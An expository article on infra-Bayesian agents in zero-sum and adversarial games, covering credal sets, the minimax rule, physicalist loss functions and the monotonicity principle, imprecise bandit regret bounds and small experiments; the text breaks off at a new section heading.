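# Zero-sum and adversarial games between infra-Bayesian agents

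## What infra-Bayesian agents minimise, and what it means for two of them to be opposed

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents in a world too complicated for them to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it by modifying Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution over what might happen and picks the policy (a plan of action for every situation it might meet) with the lowest expected loss. An infra-Bayesian agent instead holds a set of distributions, with no weights on them. It judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy for which this is lowest.

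This already looks like a game against an enemy. Whether the theory can also describe real enemies, meaning two infra-Bayesian agents with exactly opposite interests, depends mostly on what their losses are functions of. Opposition works quite differently for agents whose losses are functions of their own actions and observations than for agents whose losses are functions of which computations the universe runs.

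### Why one prior is not enough

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a full probabilistic description of an environment, and a prior that assigns probabilities to them. If the prior assigns the true environment a nonzero probability, which learning theorists call the realizable case, the learner's predictions eventually converge to the true probabilities. The convergence theorems don't apply if the prior assigns the true environment probability zero.

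*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the failure with a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, this learner gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. If the coin strictly alternates, the estimate settles at one half, which is a crude but tolerable description. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles, and it leans furthest the wrong way just before each switch. After fifteen flips the learner gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%, and the next sixteen flips all come up heads. After thirty-one flips it gives heads a probability of two thirds, and the next thirty-two flips all come up tails.

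Other agents cause this problem because, as Kosoy told Filan (2022) in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, agents who try to predict one another cannot all be realizable to each other. If Omega had a perfect model of Bob and Bob had a perfect model of Omega, Bob's model would contain a perfect model of himself, and he could do the opposite of what it predicted. An agent also has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the agent does.

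A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that exact simulation matters so much for learning. Suppose a learner must find out whether the labels on some graphs give the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices all joined to each other) or of the largest independent set (a set with no two joined). Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one it is by asking for the label of a graph whose $n$ vertices are all joined, where the answers are $n$ and 1. Another participant granted the point but called such cases contrived, arguing that a class of hypotheses is very unlikely to be possible to write down, feasible to learn, and still contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe, but the objection still has some force for games, because a modeller can make a toy opponent as simple as she likes, and a single prior may do perfectly well against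 it.

Gelb also considers a Bayesian, Bob, whose opponent isn't simple. The opponent, Omega, is an excellent predictor. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and chooses which one to ask Bob. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob has one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, and whichever question Omega asks, Bob gives one of the answers a probability of at least one half. He expects to gain at least 0.05 dollars by betting on that answer, so he bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in the other three quarters Omega can pick a question he gets wrong. His average result is therefore $0.25\times1.10-0.75\times1=-0.475$ dollars a round. Gelb notes that to avoid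 this, Bob would have to stop assuming that his bet has no influence on the true answer.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the story, keeps a set of every joint distribution that Bob might have chosen, including the one in which Omega asks exactly the questions she would get wrong. Every pattern of bets has an expected loss under some distribution in this set. Declining to bet loses nothing under any of them, so she declines.

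### Credal sets and the decision rule

Ingrid's belief is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains the limits of sequences of its members. The idea is older than infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces the long history of such models, and Kosoy, in an earlier interview with Filan, said her own contribution was to connect them to reinforcement learning theory and generalise them.

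With two outcomes, a distribution is a single number and a credal set is an interval, such as Kosoy's example of 0.3 to 0.45. With more outcomes, a credal set is a convex body of higher dimension. A credal set can express one property of the world and leave everything else open. For example, the hypothesis that all the even-placed bits in an infinite sequence are zero corresponds to the set of all distributions that make this certain. These distributions can imply anything about the odd-placed bits, which may even be uncomputable.

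Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average over the set and go back to a single distribution. Kosoy answered that an average makes definite predictions about things the agent knows nothing about. Suppose an agent models the odd bits of a sequence as fair coin flips, when in reality a third of them are ones. It can then fail to converge on the even bits too, although one of its hypotheses about them is correct. An agent with a credal set does at least as well as its worst case over that set, as long as the set contains the true distribution.

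In symbols, let $L$ be the loss function, which gives each outcome a number that the agent wants low, and let $K(\pi)$ be the credal set over outcomes that the agent considers possible if it follows policy $\pi$. The agent solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in K(\pi)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[L].$$

Kosoy usually explains the rule in terms of utility, where the agent maximises the smallest expected utility. Setting the loss to a constant minus the utility gives the formula above. Requiring the set to be convex does not change the maximum expected loss, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between the expected losses of the distributions mixed.

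For a small example, take Kosoy's interval as the probability $p$ of rain, and let an agent choose whether to carry an umbrella.

| Action | Loss if it rains | Loss if dry | Expected loss | Worst case for $0.3\le p\le0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | $10p$ | 4.5 |

The infra-Bayesian agent carries the umbrella. A Bayesian who took the midpoint of the interval, 0.375, would expect to lose 3.75 without it and would leave it at home. If the true probability is 0.3, the infra-Bayesian agent loses more by carrying the umbrella than the average of 3 it would have lost without it.

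It is tempting to object that the worst case is always some catastrophe, so that the agent will think about nothing else. But the maximum runs over expected losses, and a disaster counts only as much as the highest probability that the set gives it. The agent can also hold several credal sets $K_1, K_2, \dots$ as rival hypotheses, with an ordinary prior $\zeta$ over them, and minimise

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \max_{P\in K_i(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[L].$$

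A hypothesis under which the agent loses everything whatever it does adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The objection still applies within any one credal set, where the agent treats what it doesn't know as if an adversary had chosen it.

The later parts of the theory need a slightly more general object, called an ultracontribution. A contribution is a measure like a probability distribution, except that its total mass may be less than 1. An ultracontribution is a non-empty closed convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Because the total mass can be less than 1, an agent can rule out some possibilities without rescaling the rest. The agent still evaluates a policy by its largest expected loss over the set. In the umbrella example, the set now includes the measure with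 0.2 on rain and 0.3 on dry, because it lies below the distribution with 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for leaving the umbrella is still 4.5, because losses are non-negative and so a smaller measure cannot raise the expected loss.

If losses could be negative, the smaller measures would matter. Every ultracontribution contains the zero measure, whose expected loss is always 0, so the worst-case expected loss could never be below 0. If one agent has the loss $L$, its opponent should therefore have the loss $c-L$, with the constant $c$ large enough to keep it non-negative, because $-L$ would give the wrong answers.

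### Zero-sum games

Two loss functions on the same outcomes are opposed if their sum is constant, so that whatever one agent gains the other loses. A game with such losses is zero-sum. (Strictly the constant should be 0, but adding a constant to a player's losses doesn't change which of two probability distributions over outcomes she prefers.)

Suppose a guard can watch one of two rooms, and a thief can enter one. The first room holds goods worth 3 and the second holds goods worth 1. The thief steals everything in the room he enters unless the guard is watching it. The guard's loss is the value stolen, and the thief's loss is 3 minus that value. The best guarantee the guard can get from a fixed choice is a loss of at most 1, by always watching the first room, since she could lose 3 if she always watched the second. The thief can't guarantee with a fixed choice that she loses anything, because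 she might be watching the room he enters.

A mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's moves, closes this gap. Let the guard watch the first room with probability $p$. Her expected loss is $3(1-p)$ if the thief enters the first room and $p$ if he enters the second. These are equal at $p=3/4$, where she loses 3/4 on average whatever he does. The thief can enter the first room with probability 1/4, and then she loses 3/4 on average whatever *she* does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet when both players have finitely many moves. This is the minimax theorem. If $A$ is the table of one player's losses, and $p$ and $q$ are the two mixed strategies, then

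$$\min_p\max_q\ p^{\top}Aq\;=\;\max_q\min_p\ p^{\top}Aq .$$

The common number is the value of the game, here 3/4.

The guard's calculation is the infra-Bayesian decision rule with a credal set that contains every distribution over the thief's moves. The adversary in the rule is a figure of speech. Kosoy described the rule to Filan as acting as if an adversary selects the distribution. The thief, unlike the weather in the umbrella example, has losses. He may also have a different credal set from the guard's, because the definition of opposed losses doesn't restrict either player's beliefs.

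Mixed strategies also require that a player can randomise in private. Infra-Bayesian theory mostly works with deterministic policies and treats a coin or a random number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased or visible to someone else. If the thief can see the guard's coin before he moves, her mixed strategy gives her an average loss of $\tfrac34\times1+\tfrac14\times3=1.5$, which is worse than always watching the first room.

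### What the losses are functions of

So far the guard and the thief have shared a list of outcomes, which let us add their losses. The usual formal model of an agent has no such list. It sharply separates the agent from its environment. The agent takes actions, receives observations, and has a loss defined on the resulting sequence. Such an agent is called Cartesian. Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that the rewards of two Cartesian agents are therefore defined on different spaces, which makes it hard even to say when the agents want the same thing. It is hard to say when they want opposite things for the same reason, because if $L_1$ is a function of the guard's history and $L_2$ of the thief's, $L_1+L_2$ has no meaning.

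A modeller can relate the two agents' histories by supplying a set $X$ of joint outcomes, with a map $f_1$ from each outcome to the guard's history and a map $f_2$ from each outcome to the thief's. The losses are opposed relative to $X$ if $L_1(f_1(x))+L_2(f_2(x))$ is the same for every $x$ in $X$. For chess, $X$ can be the set of possible score sheets, because each one determines what both players did and saw. But suppose the thief can replace a painting with a forgery that the guard will never detect. Her history is then the same as if he had stolen nothing, so her loss is the same too. His history is different, and presumably his loss is too, in which case the sum isn't constant. In general, opposed Cartesian losses have to ignore any difference between outcomes that either player fails to observe.

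Kosoy and Appel introduced a second kind of agent in 2021, in a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, for reasons mostly unrelated to games. A Cartesian agent describes the world from its own point of view, which leads it to some strange hypotheses. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, a towel is thrown over a camera and all the pixels go black. This event is very simple to describe in the agent's own terms, so supposing that the laws of physics change at that moment adds almost no complexity to the agent's hypothesis, though a physicist would find the idea absurd. A physicalist agent describes the universe from outside and then looks for places in it where its own source code is running. Its losses depend on which computations the universe runs and what those computations output.

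Ogren observes that all physicalist agents' loss functions have the same domain, which makes it trivial to define when two agents want the same thing. They do if their loss functions are equal, and we can similarly define them as opposed if their loss functions sum to a constant. In a finite model, the modeller must choose a list of programs that includes everything either agent cares about. A loss function may also refer to the agent's own source code, so two selfish agents that each want good experiences for themselves have different loss functions, even though the same words describe what both want. These loss functions may or may not be opposed.

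Kosoy herself doubted in 2022 that physicalism adds much to the study of agents who reason about each other's code, except for bargaining between agents in separate universes. She had no good solution yet to the problems such agents raise, but expected one to come from the Cartesian setting. She may well be right when the task is to work out how players will act in a given game. The physicalist domain helps at an earlier stage, when we need to specify what the two players disagree about and neither of them observes all of it.

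### Computational universes and manifest facts

The common domain consists of pairs $(y,\alpha)$. The computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program under consideration. The manifest facts $\alpha$ are the set of computational universes compatible with the physical world. The physical world can't contradict the true outputs, so $y$ must belong to $\alpha$.

Ogren explains $\alpha$ with the product 7×9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, the universe has run that computation somewhere. If one member gives 16 and another 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7×9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. A smaller $\alpha$ means more computations have been run.

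One program that outputs either 0 or 1 gives four pairs. The table shows each pair with the losses of the agents Alice, who wants the program to run, and Boris, who wants it not to run.

| Pair $(y,\alpha)$ | Output of the program | Does the universe run it? | Alice's loss | Boris's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\{0\})$ | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,\{1\})$ | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,\{0,1\})$ | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
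| $(1,\{0,1\})$ | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the program has a mathematically determined output, the one it would give if run, but the physical world contains no information about what that output is. The pair $(0,\{1\})$ is missing because it would mean that the physical world indicated the wrong output.

With more programs there are intermediate cases. If two programs each output 0 or 1, $\alpha=\{00,11\}$ describes a world in which it is physically manifest that the outputs agree, but not what either output is. So $\alpha$ holds more information than a list of the programs that have run.

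### Two properties called monotonicity

Alice and Boris are opposed because their losses add up to 1 in every row. Whether both can be physicalist agents depends on a condition that is easy to confuse, because of its name, with a harmless fact about expectations.

Raising a loss function never lowers its worst-case expected loss. If $L(x)\le L'(x)$ for every outcome $x$, then the expected value of $L$ is at most that of $L'$ under each measure in the set, so the maximum for $L$ is at most the maximum for $L'$. This places no restriction on either loss function, so it holds for both Alice's loss and Boris's.

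The monotonicity principle is a restriction on a single loss function. For a fixed computational universe, the loss must never rise when more computations are run:

$$\alpha\subseteq\alpha'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha').$$

Kosoy and Appel adopted the monotonicity principle, a restriction on losses, because of a property of the bridge transform, the operation that turns an agent's joint belief about computations and physics into a belief about which computations are run. (Ogren uses "monotonicity principle" for that property of the beliefs; here it always means the restriction on losses.) In the one-program world, the principle amounts to two inequalities, $L(0,\{0\})\le L(0,\{0,1\})$ and $L(1,\{1\})\le L(1,\{0,1\})$. Alice's loss satisfies both, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, while Boris's violates both. The principle therefore rules out any physicalist agent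 with Boris's loss, even with a constant added to it, so Alice has no exact opponent.

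## Modelling one opponent as uncertainty about the environment

The monotonicity principle doesn't apply to Cartesian agents, so they can have preferences like Boris's. The modeller can also give a Cartesian agent an opponent without building a second agent. She works out what the opponent might do, writes it down as a credal set, and applies the usual decision rule.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1. The modeller first lists the three moves, which are the same for both players. She can then define the agent's loss as one minus the payoff, which is never negative because it gives 0 for a win, 1 for a draw and 2 for a defeat. Next she describes what she knows about the opponent as a convex set of mixed strategies and solves the minimax problem. The arithmetic is shorter if she works with payoffs instead and has the agent maximise the smallest expected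 payoff.

Let the agent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and the opponent with probabilities $q_R$, $q_P$ and $q_S$. The agent's expected payoff is

$$r(q_S-q_P)+p(q_R-q_S)+s(q_P-q_R).$$

If the modeller knows nothing about the opponent, the credal set contains every mixed strategy. An agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 then has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. No strategy guarantees more, because every move has an expected payoff of 0 if the opponent also plays each move with probability 1/3.

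Now suppose she knows that he plays rock at least half the time. The credal set is a triangle whose corners are the strategies "always rock", "half rock, half paper" and "half rock, half scissors". The expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so its smallest value is at a corner, and she only has to compare three expected payoffs for each of her strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Against always rock | Against half rock, half paper | Against half rock, half scissors | Guaranteed payoff |
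|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Always paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each move with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last row comes from setting $s=0$, which makes the three corner values $p$, $(p-r)/2$ and $r/2$. Shifting probability from paper to rock lowers the second value and raises the third, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at $p=2r$. This gives $r=1/3$, $p=2/3$ and a guarantee of 1/6, or a worst-case expected loss of 5/6. Using scissors wouldn't raise the guarantee. If the opponent plays rock with probability 1/2, paper with 1/6 and scissors with 1/3, then rock and paper each have an expected payoff of 1/6 and scissors has −1/3, so no strategy can guarantee more than 1/6.

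The expected payoff of this mixture simplifies to $q_R-1/3$, however the opponent divides the rest of his play between paper and scissors. A Bayesian who assumed an even division would always play paper and expect 1/4, but would get 0 if the opponent never played paper. The mixture's payoff is positive only when $q_R$ exceeds 1/3. If the modeller knew only that the opponent plays rock at least a quarter of the time, he could still be playing each move with probability 1/3, and the most she could guarantee would be 0.

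In a repeated game, the credal set should describe whole sequences of moves. Suppose the opponent plays the same move every time, but the agent doesn't know which. In a single round, knowing this doesn't help, because every mixed strategy is a mixture of the three moves. Over a hundred rounds, though, the credal set contains only mixtures of the three constant sequences. The agent can play at random once, see the opponent's move, and win the other 99 rounds.

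### The whole theory as a game

If a credal set can represent an opponent, perhaps we should read every credal set that way. Wentworth (2023), in *$500 Bounty/Contest*, offered a prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism along these lines and sketched one himself. On his reading, an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that thinks its environment contains an adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary chooses an environment, which is a function from policies to distributions over outcomes. The set of environments is convex because the adversary can randomise between any two of them. Wentworth complained that the existing presentations rederived a lot of game theory in the language of measure theory without mentioning it.

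Several readers added to the prize. One of them later heard from someone who had looked closely at the theory that it might not be very insightful, and came to expect that it would reduce to game theory. Another reported that Kosoy had said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result on the equivalence. Most of the prize went to Matolcsi (2023) for *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, which starts from classical learning theory.

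Wentworth's sketch correctly describes the decision rule for an agent with a single credal set, but not for one with a prior over several. Suppose an agent gives probability $\zeta$ to the hypothesis that the opponent plays rock at least half the time, and $1-\zeta$ to the hypothesis that he might do anything. We can still describe this as a game in which chance first draws a hypothesis, then the adversary sees it and picks a strategy it allows. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the lowest probability of rock he can achieve is $\zeta/2$. The agent should therefore play each move with probability 1/3 if $\zeta$ is at most 2/3, and play the mixture of rock and paper if $\zeta$ is higher. Over many rounds it can also gather evidence about which hypothesis chance drew.

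The other omission is harder to repair. The imagined adversary aims only to make the agent's losses large, so a modeller who uses a credal set to represent a real person can easily make him more hostile than he is. Suppose the thief from the earlier example could also set fire to the first room. The guard would lose 5 unless she was watching that room, and the thief would gain nothing. If the credal set includes arson, the guard watches the first room with probability $p$ such that $5(1-p)=p$, which gives $p=5/6$, up from 3/4. A thief who only wants the goods will then enter the second room, and she loses 5/6 on average instead of 3/4.

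The modeller can leave arson out of the set if she is sure what the thief wants. His aims affect the guard's decision only through what she includes in the set. The problem doesn't come up in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses.

### Learning what the opponent can do

In all these examples the modeller knew the credal set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that has to learn it by playing a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in learning theory. In each round of the standard problem, an agent chooses one of several "arms" and sees a reward. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. In the adversarial version, an adversary can set the reward of every arm however he likes before the agent chooses.

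In Kosoy's version, the imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed credal set. Whenever the agent chooses an arm, the adversary chooses a distribution from that arm's set, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis $H$ assigns a credal set $H(x)$ to each arm $x$. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible, but not which one is true.

For rock-paper-scissors, let the arms be the agent's mixed strategies. Suppose the opponent plays rock with a fixed unknown probability $\theta$ in every round and divides the rest between paper and scissors as he pleases. If $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the best arm is 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, which guarantees an average of $\theta-1/3$ per round. If $\theta$ is below 1/3, the best arm is 1/3 rock and 2/3 scissors, which guarantees $1/3-\theta$. So the agent mainly needs to find out whether $\theta$ is above or below 1/3. If $\theta$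 is 0.2 and the agent plays the mixture with paper, it loses an average of 0.13 per round, while the mixture with scissors would have won 0.13.

The payoffs may be unknown as well. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies zero-sum games in which the players don't know the payoff table and see only the moves and a noisy payoff. Kosoy notes that imprecise bandits include an earlier model of such games as a special case. Such a game can be treated as an imprecise bandit by letting an arm be a mixed strategy, an outcome be both players' moves and the payoff, and a hypothesis be a possible payoff table. For any given table, the agent's move is independent of the opponent's and follows the mixed strategy the agent chose, and the average payoff for each pair of moves is the entry in the table, whatever the opponent does. The distributions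 over outcomes that satisfy these conditions form a credal set, and the opponent picks one of them when he picks his mixed strategy.

Kosoy measures an algorithm by its regret, which compares it with an agent that knew the credal sets from the start. She uses rewards, but if we take the loss to be a constant minus the reward, the regret is the same number:

$$\text{Regret}(N)=\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}L(x_n,y_n)\Big]-N\cdot\min_x\max_{P\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[L(x,y)].$$

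Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the arm and the outcome in round $n$, and $\nu$ ranges over all the ways the adversary can choose distributions from the true credal sets. The last term is $N$ times the value of the game.

This is a lenient standard. Suppose the opponent plays rock or scissors with equal probability in every round. An agent that plays the mixture of rock and paper earns 1/6 a round, the value of the game, so it has no regret, even though always playing rock would have earned 1/2. Kosoy accepts the weaker measure because stronger ones are often intractable in zero-sum games. She also points out that existing algorithms for adversarial bandits can handle problems with few arms, which must include rock-paper-scissors with its three moves.

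Imprecise bandits are more useful when there are infinitely many arms and small changes in the arm can have large effects. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed but unknown number of leisure trips on average, and choose unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. They may all switch when some red light becomes a second too long. This example has the same structure as the opponent who plays rock with a fixed probability, because the total is stable and the adversary chooses how to divide it.

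Kosoy's learning results require, among other assumptions, that linear *equations* on the average outcome define each credal set. "He plays rock exactly half the time" qualifies, but "he plays rock at least half the time" is an inequality and doesn't. So a modeller can easily describe an opponent with a credal set that the results don't cover. Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often had poor regret bounds.

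### The algorithm and its bound

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), maintains a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and repeats a cycle:

1. Pick the plausible hypothesis under which the agent could guarantee the lowest loss, and find the arm that would guarantee it.
2. Play that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially.
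3. Discard the hypotheses that fit this average badly. After $\tau$ plays, this means those at a distance of more than $\eta/\sqrt{\tau}$ from fitting it, where $\eta$ is a parameter of the algorithm.

Optimism works here because the payoff guaranteed under the chosen hypothesis is at least the true value of the game, as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set. If the average outcome fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent has received at least that payoff. The adversary can make the agent do worse only by producing outcomes that don't fit, and these are evidence against the hypothesis. Each cycle shrinks the volume of the set by at least a constant factor, which limits how often this can happen.

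After $N$ rounds the expected regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^{2}\,C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations that define a credal set, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $R$ measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. $S$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the angle at which the credal set's equations cut the space of possible outcomes, and it is close to 0 when they barely touch it. The number of arms doesn't appear. Because the regret grows like $\sqrt N$, the average regret per round goes to zero, and in the long run the agent does as well as if it had known the credal sets all along.

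The regret bound may take a very long time to become useful. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month, and one of the three symptoms is unpredictable. Kosoy calculates $S=1$, $R\le12$, $D_Z=10$ and $D_W=5$, which makes the coefficient of $\sqrt N$ about 4,600 if $R$ is 12, before any hidden constants. If the rewards have a range of 2, this bound is weaker than the trivial bound of $2N$ for more than five million months. The true regret might be much smaller. In the special case of ordinary stochastic linear bandits, Kosoy's bound grows with the square of the dimension, but the best possible bound is known to grow only linearly with it.

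In the thesis behind the paper, also called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gives examples which prove that two of the extra terms, $R$ and $S$, are needed in any bound of this form. She also gives a bound that grows only logarithmically with $N$ if there is a suitable gap between the best arm and the others. Her post *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* describes the work as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an unreasonable amount of data. Infra-Bayesian learning passed the test, but nobody had found a computationally efficient algorithm, which she thought was probably because nobody had tried yet.

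*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improves the bound for linear bandits as part of a more general theory. The theory also covers reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, where, as in most real contests, what happens in one round can change the situation in the next. Its upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of $N$ smaller than 1. The paper doesn't address computation either.

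*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computation in robust bandits and relates them to earlier work on "smoothed" adversaries, who may choose any distribution that isn't too concentrated on a few outcomes. These distributions form a credal set. In the earlier work, the learner knows this set and has to compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight. In a robust bandit, the learner has to discover the set but only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is an easier target.

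### Experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent stores only the corner points of its set of beliefs. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent also records how well its policy would have done in them, because otherwise it could abandon a plan it had rightly judged best at the start. When they gave it a single probability distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

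The first comparison has two arms. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, for any reason. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent loses an average of 0.3 a round compared with the better arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm could lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

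The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if he predicts that the agent will take only that box. An open box always contains 1 dollar. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and both boxes when it was below. The predictor resembles an opponent who has read the agent's policy. But the agent knew his accuracy and all the payoffs, so there was no worst case to consider, and any agent that compared the expected payoffs of whole policies would have done the same.

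In the third and most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent has a prior over whether it is. The greedy Bayesian always picks the arm with the higher expected reward. The Thompson agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

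| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% risky | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
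| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one with a very wrong prior. When nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The numbers fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

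On the same assumption, a Bayesian who knows which arm is better should avoid it whenever she thinks the world has more than a 4% chance of being risky, because $0.7-10\times0.04=0.3$. A prior of 10% would have made her cautious too, at least at first. The experiment is good evidence that a confident, mistaken prior is dangerous, but much weaker evidence against using a prior at all.

The simulations don't yet test the agent against a real opponent, because only the predictor responds to what the agent does. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses, finitely many outcomes, and problems where nothing carries over from one round to the next. Another limitation Aryal and colleagues list is that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, partly because they compare the agent with the best policy for the true world. In the first experiment, an agent that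 always pulls the second arm can have a regret of 0.3 every round on their measure, but it has none on Kosoy's, because 0.4 a round is the most any agent could have guaranteed.

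## When both players reason from the worst case

In the games so far, only one player has had a credal set. If the opponent is also an infra-Bayesian agent, both players judge their prospects by the worst case, so their preferences may not be exactly opposed even when their losses are.

### The gap between opposed losses and opposed evaluations

Suppose A and B have reached a chess endgame that neither of them understands. If they play on, one of them will win, and each knows only that B's probability of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. The loser loses 1 and the winner loses nothing, so their losses always add up to 1. In the worst case, A expects to lose 0.6, because B's probability of winning may be as high as 0.6, and B expects to lose 0.7, because it may be as low as 0.3. These worst-case expected losses add up to 1.3. If A and B agree to a draw, each loses 0.5 for certain, so both prefer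 the draw.

Two Bayesians with the same probability for a win by B could never both strictly prefer the draw, because their expected losses add up to exactly 1. For infra-Bayesian agents with a shared credal set $K$ and losses that satisfy $L_A+L_B=c$, B's worst case is $c$ minus the *lowest* expected value of $L_A$. Therefore

$$\max_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_P[L_A]+\max_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_P[L_B]=c+\Big(\max_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_P[L_A]-\min_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_P[L_A]\Big).$$

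The excess over $c$ is the gap between A's highest and lowest expected loss. It is zero only if every distribution in the set gives her the same expected loss. In the endgame it is 0.3. Because the players share this ambiguity, both prefer any certain split in which A loses between 0.3 and 0.6 and B loses the rest, even though their total loss is the same in every outcome. They also both prefer to let a fair coin decide who plays which side, since each then expects to lose 0.5 under every distribution in the set.

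(The formula assumes that the measures have total mass 1. In an ultracontribution they can all have less, and then the evaluations may add up to less than $c$.)

If the players have different credal sets $K_A$ and $K_B$, the excess is A's highest expected loss over $K_A$ minus her lowest expected loss over $K_B$. The excess can be negative, but only if the sets have no distribution in common. For example, suppose both players are Bayesians, and A thinks B will win with probability 0.3 while B thinks he will win with probability 0.6. A expects to lose 0.3 and B expects to lose 0.4, so both turn down the draw.

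Uncertainty about each other's moves doesn't by itself create an excess if both players can randomise in private. In the earlier game with two rooms, the guard's guarantee of 3/4 and the thief's of 9/4 add up to the constant 3, as the minimax theorem requires. With deterministic strategies, the guarantees weaken to 1 and 3, which add up to 4, an excess of 1.

### An imaginary adversary for each player

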